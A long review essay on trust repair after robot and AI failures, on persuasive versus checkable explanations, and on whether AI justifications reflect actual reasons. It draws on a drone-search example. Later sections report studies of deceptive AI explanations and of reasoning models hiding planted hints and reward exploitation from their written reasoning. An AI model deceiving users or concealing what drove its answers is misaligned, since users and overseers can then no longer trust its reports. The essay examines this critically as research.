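Malle and Phillips conclude that people blame the robot for the particular action but still appreciate its general competence to make trustworthy decisions. The searcher may remain angry that the drone reported her but accept that it considered the right things. She could also use the justification to predict what it will do next time, and stop telling it things she would not want the organisers to know. Her trust would then be more accurate, though not necessarily higher.

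This is harder to reconcile with Kox and colleagues' finding that explaining a choice failed to repair perceptions of benevolence and integrity. One difference is that Malle and Phillips compared justifications with mere explanations, and a justification can restore more trust than an explanation without restoring all the trust that the action destroyed. Another is that participants in the military game faced the hazard themselves, which makes it harder to respect the principle behind a choice, whereas Malle and Phillips describe people who observed the robot's action.

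### Apology, denial, compensation and silence

Giving reasons is only one way to repair trust. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan. It pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 participants in total, that compared an attempt to repair trust with no attempt. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood described the overall effect as "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

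In the puzzle experiment, giving a reason was associated with trust 6.3 points higher when the game continued and 3.3 points lower when it restarted, an average gain of only 1.5. The loss could be due to chance, but a designer can't conclude from a small average that a reason will be useless after every kind of failure.

*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (Nagy, Khavas and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the experiment in Nagy's thesis, compared five ways a robot can respond after letting someone down: apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence. In the online experiment, a robot repeatedly let participants down, through either poor performance or moral violations, and gave the same kind of response each time. Compensation was the most effective response, increasing trust and willingness to work with the robot again and reducing discomfort.

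The repetition may have favoured compensation. If the searcher hears for the third time that wet clay weakened the signal, she will wonder why the drones keep sending her to clay. An extra scan of her next site is useful every time, whether or not she believes the explanation. But the scan does not tell her when the next failure will come, so it may restore her goodwill without improving her judgement of the advice.

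The meta-analysis came out several months before the Utrecht experiment was published, and its ranking could cover only the strategies that earlier researchers had tested. The categories also overlap. Nagy lists six components of a full apology, including an explanation of the offence and an offer to repair the damage. A study in which the robot says only "I'm sorry" therefore tests a quite different message from one in which it gives a full apology, although both messages are called apologies.

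One of the six components is a promise not to repeat the error, which is risky when the machine will repeat it. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, an online study of repeated failures, trust fell significantly more when a robot broke a promise than when it had given a general apology. Every noisy detector will miss another target sooner or later, so the drones should not promise that it won't happen again.

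Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that denial caused more discomfort than apology or compensation after both kinds of failure. But shifting the blame without denying the failure can be fairly effective. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and gave one of several explanations. The most effective explanation blamed external factors, and the least effective blamed the robot's own integrity. Designers may therefore be tempted to have robots blame external factors whatever the true cause.

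It is often unclear whether an adviser that works with probabilities should apologize. If the searcher finds nothing at a site with a 20 percent chance of a target, "Sorry, we were wrong" would wrongly suggest that the advice was bad. An apology makes more sense if the drones used the wrong figure for their detector when they calculated the 20 percent.

### Reasons that people do not believe

Giving no reason may be better than giving one that sounds false. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) studied a suspiciously generous offer. They call the bad intentions and hidden risks that people imagine behind such offers "phantom costs". In an online survey, people read about a stranger, either a human or a robot, who had cookies left over after eating with friends and offered them one. In half of the scenarios, the stranger would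 also pay them two dollars to eat it.

The story about friends was the same in every version, but people found it far less plausible from the robot (2.75 on a scale from 1 to 7) than from the human (5.45). Among the 292 people in the analysis, those who found the story less plausible trusted the stranger less, suspected worse intentions and were less likely to accept the cookie.

This does not quite show that implausible reasons lower trust. Lebrun and colleagues did not vary the plausibility of the robot's story or measure trust before the offer, as they acknowledge. People who dislike robots might have found the story implausible and also distrusted the robot for other reasons. Participants rated the story's plausibility only after deciding about the cookie and judging the stranger's intentions, so those who had refused may have become more critical of it. The robot had not failed at anything,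 so the result applies only indirectly to trust repair.

Still, the findings suggest that it is risky for a drone to give human excuses. If a drone said it missed a target because it was tired, as a human guide might, the searcher would probably wonder what its designers were trying to hide. Reasons about sensors, batteries and weather are safer because they match what people think a drone can do. However, people could find a false reason about a battery more convincing than a true one about an unfamiliar software fault.

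### Restored ratings and restored reliance

Most of these experiments measured what people said about a robot after it failed, not whether they kept using it. The firefighting game could not have measured free choice well, because players needed the robot for some fires regardless of how they felt about it.

This distinction affects how many targets a searcher finds. Suppose 20 percent of the sites the drones suggest hold a target, compared with 10 percent of the sites she picks herself. If she stops following the drones after a missed target, she can expect to find two targets in her next 20 digs instead of four. A message that raises her rating of the drones won't recover the two lost finds if she keeps digging at her own sites.

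An error may also lower people's ratings of a robot without making them less willing to follow it. Correia and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which people considered a faulty robot less reliable and less trustworthy, but were just as willing to carry out its unusual requests, such as disposing of letters or pouring out orange juice. In an experiment by Robinette and colleagues, people tended to follow a robot in an emergency evacuation whether or not it had made errors earlier. A successful apology could have raised the ratings in either case, but people's willingness to follow the robot did not need to be restored. The people in the evacuation arguably relied on the robot too much already.

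*The Robot That Showed Remorse* found a hint of the opposite pattern. A robot built up trust, misheard the participant, and then apologised with remorse, apologised without remorse, or did not apologise. Its response had no significant effect on what people believed about the robot, but had a barely significant effect on how trustingly they behaved. The study had few participants, so the effect on behaviour could easily be due to chance.

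The timing of an attempt to repair trust may matter more for behaviour than for ratings. Webb and colleagues cite another experiment by Robinette and colleagues, in which a robot that had earlier failed led people out of a building in a simulated emergency. Fewer people followed the robot when it tried to repair trust after the failure than when it tried during the emergency. In Webb and colleagues' own game, players read the reason for a refusal at the moment of refusal, and their ratings still fell sharply. A rating taken just after a failure may therefore be a poor guide to what a person will do when she next needs help.

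Among the experiments on errors, those by Dzindolet and colleagues come closest to connecting trust and reliance, because the students who knew why the aid might err both trusted it more and relied on it more. But greater reliance is a successful repair only if the advice is good enough to justify it. After a sensor ices over, the searcher should go back to following the drones when the ice has gone. If a message persuades her to do so earlier, she will miss targets.

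## Why justifications can lead people to accept wrong advice

A justification can make the searcher more willing to go west in two ways. It can persuade her that the advice is likely to be right, which raises her estimate of p, the chance that it is right, in the checking rule. It can also help her check the advice, by raising d, the chance of catching an error, or lowering c, the effort of looking. She may then go west because she looked for a fault and found none.

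A justification can reassure people or help them check the advice, but only help with checking lets them tell good advice from bad. "The new route should find 3.1 targets, the old one 2.6" sounds equally convincing whether or not the detector that the figures depend on is working. A study that measures only reliance can't separate reassurance from help with checking. When Dzindolet and colleagues told students why an aid might err, for example, the students relied on it more, but they may have felt reassured or may have learned which of its answers to doubt.

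### Counting right and wrong acceptances

Suppose the drones make 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and searchers accept 70 percent of both the right and the wrong ones. Suppose also that a persuasive justification raises acceptance to 90 percent for all recommendations, while a justification that helps searchers check the advice raises it to 90 percent only for the right ones.

| Justification | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Overall compliance | Share of accepted advice that is wrong |
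|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 14 | 70% | 20% |
| Persuasive | 72 | 18 | 90% | 20% |
| Helps with checking | 72 | 14 | 86% | 16% |

Each justification adds 16 correct acceptances, but the persuasive one also adds 4 wrong ones. A researcher who measured only compliance would prefer the persuasive one, because its compliance rate is 90 percent, compared with 86 percent for the other.

Some studies instead measure "appropriate reliance", the share of cases in which people accept right advice or reject wrong advice. This is a better measure than compliance, but it also rises under pure persuasion, from 62 to 74 percent in the example, because most of the advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Their effect on acceptance did not differ significantly between right and wrong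 advice, and the paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell the two apart. But the experiment doesn't establish that the explanations were purely persuasive either, because people who saw them did not override wrong advice measurably less often.

The last column of the table shows "false trust", which *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines as the share of answers people judge correct that are in fact wrong. Pure persuasion leaves this share at 20 percent, even though wrong acceptances rise from 14 to 18. Extreme caution can also keep the share low. A searcher who accepts only one recommendation, which happens to be right, has no false trust but has rejected 79 other right ones. Researchers therefore need to report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately.

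In the false-trust experiment, people judged more of a language model's answers correct when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written after the answer. Among the kinds of explanation, false trust was lowest when people saw both the strengths and weaknesses of an answer. This fits Srinivasan and Thomason's results on showing people reasons against an assistant's answer.

### Explanations that raised acceptance of all advice

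Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations from an AI improve people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in these experiments was usually much better at the task than the people were. In one experiment, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 51 percent of the time on their own and 75 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time. When the AI is this much better, people can improve just by agreeing with it more often.

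Bansal and colleagues therefore tested AI systems that were about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI judged 84 percent of the reviews correctly and answered 65 percent of the LSAT questions correctly. Everyone who had its help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was either highlighted words or phrases in the review or, for LSAT questions, a short argument the researchers had prepared for the recommended answer.

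On the beer reviews, people were right 82 percent of the time alone and 89 percent of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. The AI alone was right 84 percent of the time. When people also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, they were right 88 percent of the time, and in none of the three tasks did any kind of explanation make people significantly more accurate than the recommendation and confidence alone. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommendation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

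These effects could cancel out even though the AI was usually right. It was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews. People who saw only its confidence scored 89 percent overall, so they must have accepted at least 87 percent of its right answers. That left little room for explanations to increase acceptance of right answers. A gain of 2 percentage points in accuracy on the 42 reviews the AI got right would roughly cancel a loss of 10 points on the 8 it got wrong.

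The exception was the book reviews, where explaining the recommendation improved accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes in this task were mostly on reviews that people found easy, so participants noticed them and learned to be wary. Elsewhere, few people seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. In a sample of participants' descriptions of how they worked, 5 percent of those shown explanations mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning, while 9 percent said the explanations helped them read faster.

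The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. This made people agree with the AI less in those cases, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. People who doubt a recommendation still have to find the right answer, and they also have to notice the occasional mistake the AI makes with high confidence.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that explanations from language models increased reliance but not accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggested a possible reason. People who saw only the AI's predictions relied more on accurate predictions than on inaccurate ones, and this difference was smaller among people who saw explanations. The paper also cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on features or rules often did not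 improve decisions more than the AI's prediction alone.

### Explanations that made checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that earlier explanations had failed because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. In five studies, 731 participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Participants could therefore check the answer by following the path, without solving the maze.

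The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. This makes sense for the small mazes, which were so easy that the path saved people little work. The same path written as a list of moves ("left, up, right") did not reduce over-reliance any more than giving no explanation, presumably because people had to trace it through the maze themselves.

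When the researchers coloured the part of the path beyond the wall blue, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent. People therefore responded to how much effort checking took and how much they gained from it, broadly as the checking rule recommends.

The mazes were an unusually favourable test because every wrong answer came with a visible error. By contrast, a route to an empty site looks the same as a route to a target. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge they do not know whether their account applies when the decision itself is uncertain.

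Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. They look for complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Of the 29 tasks they tabulate from earlier studies, five had explanations that allowed verification, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, only three showed it, and in those three, people did as well with just the AI's recommendation and confidence.

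Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, which makes this perfect match less convincing. The maze studies are stronger evidence because the researchers deliberately varied how easy the explanation was to check.

Highlighting text to justify an answer can help in one task and fail in another. If an AI highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that gives Einstein's birthplace, the reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. If it highlights praise in a film review, the reader still can't tell whether the review is positive overall, because the last paragraph may be negative.

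Even very poor advice can be useful if people can verify it. Fok and Weld imagine a person who identifies 80 percent of images correctly and has help from an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. If the AI's explanations let her recognise every right answer, she can accept those and do the rest herself, so she is right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent of the time. If the explanations persuaded her without helping her check the answers, they would make her much less accurate.

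Advice that one option is the best of several is harder to verify. Fok and Weld predict that if the question were which of three exits is nearest, showing a path to one exit would do little to help someone verify the answer, but showing the shortest paths to all three would help. The searcher likewise needs the odds and distances for the other sites to verify that west is the best choice.

Written arguments can sometimes help people check too. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also used LSAT questions but found a very different pattern from Bansal and colleagues:

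| Help with LSAT questions | Agreed with right predictions | Recovered from wrong predictions | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The figures imply that the AI was right 60 percent of the time. People who saw only its predictions would have done better by copying every answer. Those who also read the language model's explanations beat the AI by more than 12 points. Persuasion can explain why they agreed more often with the AI's correct predictions, but not why they also answered correctly more often when the AI was wrong.

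Part of the difference may come from who or what wrote the explanations. Bansal and colleagues wrote an argument for each wrong option in the same concise style as the argument for the right one. A language model may give more detailed reasoning, or argue less skilfully for a wrong answer, and either would make its mistakes easier to find.

### Fluent reasons from language models

Language models usually give reasons without being asked, and their reasons often sound fluent even when the answer is wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability that the model assigned to its answer, which users do not normally see.

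People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the default explanations. In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations of three lengths with three levels of stated certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

When the wording matched the model's own confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. These improvements are separate because someone can judge a model's accuracy correctly on average and still not know which answers to doubt. The researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, so the matched wording may have been more informative than it would be in everyday use, where a model might be confident about nearly everything.

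*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of explanations and links to outside web pages. Each of 308 participants answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional language model called Theta, which was right half the time. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

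| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without help, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. Explanations increased acceptance of both, and Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the increases. When there were no sources, participants rated how well the explanation justified the answer at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so they seem to have been almost unable to tell which explanations supported wrong answers.

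Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as we would expect if they helped people check the answers. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When people who had sources were given a wrong answer, they got the question right 37 percent of the time if they clicked and 24 percent if they did not. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so clicking may not explain the whole difference. The links were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that useless or fake ones might make wrong answers more convincing.

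Some explanations for wrong answers contained information that contradicted the answer. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, along with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People still accepted 69.7 percent of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect those particular questions.

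Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, studied explanations written to support false claims. Their 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true". An AI then labelled each statement true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half saw only the label, and the rest also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Roughly half of the feedback was deceptive.

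Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than wrong labels alone did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations, perhaps because invented evidence can be tailored to convince the reader. Doing well on a test of reflective thinking did not necessarily protect people. Explanations were less credible when the label did not follow from the reasons given, and readers can notice this flaw without knowing the facts. But a label can follow logically from false reasons, so this check would miss many deceptive explanations.

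The researchers generated several explanations for each statement and selected among them, so the ones people saw were probably better than a typical GPT-3 response. One of the published trivia examples also seems to have its labels reversed. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. If the experiment contained the same error, at least one "deceptive" explanation persuaded people of something true. The results for news headlines do not depend on this example.

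### When persuasion pays

Persuasion can still improve decisions. In the example of 100 recommendations, it added 16 right acceptances and only 4 wrong ones. Let G be the gain when the searcher accepts a right recommendation that she would otherwise have rejected, and H the loss when she accepts a wrong one. If persuasion raises acceptance equally for right and wrong advice, it pays when

p × G > (1 − p) × H

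At p = 0.8, the persuasive justification helps unless a wrong acceptance loses more than four times what a right one gains. Suppose a right acceptance gains 30 points (G) and a wrong one loses 100 (H), because a wrong route leads over unstable ground. The justification then adds 16 right acceptances and 4 wrong ones, gaining 16 × 30 = 480 points and losing 4 × 100 = 400. If the drones' accuracy falls to 75 percent, it adds 15 right acceptances and 5 wrong ones, gaining 450 points and losing 500. She would then be better off without the justification, but she might not notice, because the message would sound the same as before.

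G also depends on what she would have done otherwise. If her own choice of site is nearly as good as the drones', persuading her gains little. Fok and Weld therefore recommend judging reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, rather than by how a particular piece of advice turned out. By that standard, persuading someone to follow a better forecaster can help even if she can't verify any single forecast.

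Kim and colleagues found that sources alone reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, but adding an explanation led people to accept more right answers. If people responded in the same way to a model that was right 90 percent of the time, they would answer about 74 percent of questions correctly with both sources and an explanation, and about 69 percent with sources alone. Sources alone would lead to more correct answers only if the model were right less than about 57 percent of the time. These estimates are rough, because people might check a better model's answers less often.

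Time pressure strengthens the case for persuasion, because checking advice does not help a searcher who has to move before she can finish. Policy-based justifications also helped in the treasure hunt, where the drones gave good advice. But persuasive messages do not always save time. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, persuasive explanations made response times longer and more variable.

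Another objection is that if an AI is so reliable that people should simply agree with it, they may not need to be involved at all. The searcher is needed to dig, but a doctor reviewing an AI's diagnosis is there to catch mistakes. Bansal and colleagues call it "ethically fraught" to use explanations that merely make doctors more compliant. Fok and Weld are more willing to accept persuasion when the AI performs better than the person but the rules require a human decision, because persuasion can bring the person's results closer to the AI's. The patient may benefit, but the doctor's approval then provides little protection against the AI's errors.

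Persuading people to follow advice is easiest to defend when the advice is reliably better than their own judgement, mistakes do little harm and there is no time for a useful check. An adaptive adviser may stop meeting these conditions within hours. In a drone search, for example, a designer could have each drone test its detector over a known target before every flight. If the detector failed, the system could tell the searcher about the fault and stop showing the comparison meant to persuade them.

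## Whether a justification must be the system's actual reason

Suppose again that the drones turn the route west because low batteries keep them near their base. A separate program then looks for a reason to give the searcher, and finds that the west offers twice the chance of a target. The message is true and gives her a good reason to go, but the drones didn't choose the route for that reason. Whether the message should lead her to trust the drones depends on what she is trusting them to do. They may be right about this trip even if they are not likely to give good advice on the next one.

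### The argument that justification is enough

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people can trust a system without knowing why it decided as it did. Their argument has five steps:

1. Motivating reasons, which move an agent to act, differ from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because the blood service will test him for a disease he may have caught. That is his motivating reason, but it does not justify putting patients at risk when his doctor could have tested him.
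2. An explanation has to give the motivating reason, and the usual tools cannot find it in a complex model. One of them, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around a single case, such as a rejected loan application. Another applicant would get a different formula, so the formula does not describe how the model decides.
3. Trust does not depend on understanding. People trust paracetamol because of clinical trials and regulators, although scientists still do not fully understand how it works. And if people understood that a rule for allocating kidneys penalised drivers of red sports cars, they would trust it less.
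4. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can give without looking inside the model. An appeal court similarly reviews the reasons in a judge's written opinion, not what really moved the judge.
5. People can therefore trust a model that is reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain it.

The claim depends heavily on the word "reliable". The paper's abstract leaves the word out and claims that being justifiable is enough, but the paracetamol example does not support that version. People trust the drug because trials showed that it works, and an equally good argument for an untested drug should not persuade them to take it.

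The comparison with an appeal court also has a weakness. The court normally accepts the trial judge's findings of fact, including which witnesses were credible, so it relies on the judge's honesty about things it does not check. Babic and colleagues grant that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. Even if a bribed judge writes an impeccable opinion, the bribe casts doubt on everything the court accepted without checking.

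Their idea of a justification is also quite different from a drone's message, because they mainly mean an ethical defence of how a system distributes benefits and harms. For example, a patient placed 57th in a queue for kidneys could ask whether the ranking reflects medical need and ignores race. They doubt that machines should produce such defences, because facts alone cannot settle which values should come first. So even if their argument succeeds, it gives little support to an adviser that writes its own justifications.

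### One route and fifty routes

If the searcher can check the grounds for a single recommendation, the drones' actual reason for making it hardly matters. Suppose she can see the readings for both sites, knows that the detector works and knows the terrain between the sites. She can then work out for herself that the west is better, trusting the argument rather than the drones, and her conclusion would hold even if they had chosen the west by tossing a coin.

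But she has to check whether the stated reasons are complete as well as true, because a program that looks for reasons after making a recommendation may leave out the reasons against it. It could correctly report that the western site offers twice the chance of a target but omit that the path there is flooded.

If she can't check for omissions, the value of a convincing argument depends on how easily the program could have found one for a bad route. Suppose 80 percent of routes are good, and the program finds a convincing argument for 95 percent of the good ones. If it also finds one for 90 percent of bad routes, hearing a convincing argument raises the chance that the route is good only from 80 to 81 percent. If it finds one for just 30 percent of bad routes, the chance rises to 93 percent. An argument constructed after the route was chosen can be good evidence if bad advice is hard to argue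 for.

Suppose she receives fifty routes over a season and cannot check any of them. The drones choose the sites nearest their base, which happen to be the most promising ones. Each route comes with a true message about the odds, so she wrongly concludes that the drones choose the sites with the best odds. When the organisers move the base, the nearest sites are poor and the advice gets worse. The program can still send her a true message, perhaps that the walk is short. Someone who knew about the batteries could have predicted the change, but nothing in the messages indicated it would happen.

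Babic and colleagues could reply that she does not need to know the system's motive, because fifty good recommendations are evidence that the next one will be good. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no prior knowledge of the success rate, gives a 51/52, or 98 percent, chance of another success after 50 out of 50, regardless of how the recommendations were produced. People came to trust paracetamol in much the same way, from its track record.

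Justifications can even make the record more informative. If sound advice leads to a target 20 percent of the time and poor advice 10 percent, fifty digs should produce about 10 finds with sound advice and about 5 with poor advice, and luck can easily hide the difference. An inspector who compares each message with the detector readings can see whether the advice was reasonable before anyone digs.

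However, unless somebody does the inspecting, the searcher knows only that the adviser gave fifty justifications, not whether its recommendations were justified. The formula also assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, but an adaptive adviser may have changed since then.

Babic and colleagues discuss a related case in which decision-makers in a flu outbreak treat the sickest patients first, find that this has produced a racial imbalance, and switch to treating the poorest. The patients treated may look fairly balanced as a group, but Babic and colleagues think the decision-makers should at least disclose the switch and give a reason for it. To detect an undisclosed switch, someone would have to know which rule was in use, which is close to knowing the motivating reason.

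A checked record of a system's past advice can support trust while the system and its surroundings stay much the same. Knowing the system's actual reason for its advice helps people predict when that record will stop being a good guide.

### Justifications taken from a program's design

A designer can avoid this problem by drawing the advice and its justification from the same knowledge. Swartout (1983) did this in *XPLAIN* for a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to a poisonous one.

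An earlier version of the program could explain itself only by translating its code into English. It could report that a calcium level above 10 made it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75, but not why high calcium called for a smaller dose. Its programmers had used that medical knowledge to write the code, but the program could run without it, just as a person can follow a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder does. When medical students and fellows tried the program in 1979, they asked, among other things, why it would reduce a dose temporarily. The programmers could have written answers by hand, but anyone who later changed the code might have forgotten to update them.

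Swartout instead had a second program write the adviser and keep a record of how it did so:

1. It started with medical facts. For example, digitalis, low potassium and high calcium all make it more likely that the wrong part of the heart will set the rhythm, which can be fatal.
2. It also had general principles of treatment, such as giving less of a drug to patients who have a condition that makes its dangerous effects worse.
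3. It searched the facts for conditions that fitted this principle and found low potassium and high calcium.
4. It wrote a check for each condition and recorded the fact and principle behind it.

When a doctor asked why the adviser requested the potassium level, the system used this record to answer that low potassium and digitalis have the same dangerous effect, so it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. This is a normative reason for a smaller dose, and it is also why the program contained that step.

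The method ensures that the justification matches the program, but not that the underlying medical knowledge is correct. If the facts wrongly listed a harmless condition as dangerous, the adviser would reduce doses unnecessarily and give a faithful justification for doing so. Swartout also had the system prompt its developers for any numerical weights it needed. It could therefore justify reducing a dose, but presumably not using a factor of 0.75 rather than 0.6.

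The treasure hunt's environment-based justifications and the explanations from the scout with the faulty camera each came from the same map or model as the advice they accompanied.

### Influences that language models leave out

A language model learns from examples and feedback rather than from handwritten rules with recorded purposes, and it generates reasons the same way it generates answers. Researchers therefore cannot look up its actual reason for an answer, but they can introduce one. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

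*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 Anthropic study, used this method. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25 percent of such cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so brevity does not explain the omission. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time.

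Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to it in 10,276 cases. Another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
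| Data attached to the question gave this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7 percent, and individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The lowest rate in the table is the most worrying for an adviser that revises its recommendations, because it suggests that a model may stick to its earlier advice and give some other reason for doing so.

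These figures do not show that models became more faithful after 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, but Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have been updated. The rate also depends on the scoring method. A second method, which first searched for key phrases, gave a rate of 97.3 percent for the professor hint instead of 53.9. Models probably often mentioned the professor without making clear that they had relied on him.

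Users often read only the final answer, not the reasoning that precedes it. In Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a keyword search of 10,506 cases from the same experiment compared the two:

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the preceding reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the final answer | 32.4% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
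| Only in the final answer | 0.5% |

More than half of the final answers therefore left out an influence that the reasoning seemed to mention. These omissions may be due to brevity rather than concealment, because the models had only been told to select an answer. The keywords were also a crude measure, since words such as "source" and "evaluation" can appear in thousands of words of reasoning for unrelated reasons.

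Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without them, although models trained to reason at length did better. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an Anthropic study that traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model constructed plausible reasoning to fit an answer it had been given.

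A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful in such cases. A long calculation is therefore more likely to show how the model reached its answer than a paragraph defending a judgement the model could have made immediately.

### Whether stated reasons predict the next answer

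To a searcher who will receive many recommendations, a reason is useful if it helps her predict what the adviser will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. A model might, for example, decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the benefit as

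(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80 to 86 percent scores 0.06 / 0.20 = 30 percent, because it removes 30 percent of the errors. The models scored between 11 and 37 percent, so their explanations contained useful information about how they would decide similar cases.

But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, a car could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the stated principle would have led a reader to predict that it would go straight again, but it chose to swerve, killing the men in both cases.

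Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Average scores within each model family fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36 percent to 28–33 percent. The researchers emphasise that models explained themselves better than other models did, which suggests they have some access to their own decision-making. But the other models' explanations provided about nine tenths of the benefit.

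This helps the case for justifiability. A reason from outside the system can predict its next answer if the system usually does what there is good reason to do. A model that diagnoses heart disease sensibly will respond to chest pain, and another model can predict that without access to its internals. Outside reasons are least useful when something unexpected drives the answer, such as a hint, a low battery or the sex of the people in the road, which is also when the searcher most needs to know the actual reason.

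In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that both people and language models predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions more accurately after reading its explanations. When language models made the predictions, explanations written after the answer helped about as much as step-by-step reasoning written before it. So a justification written after a decision may still help predict the next one.

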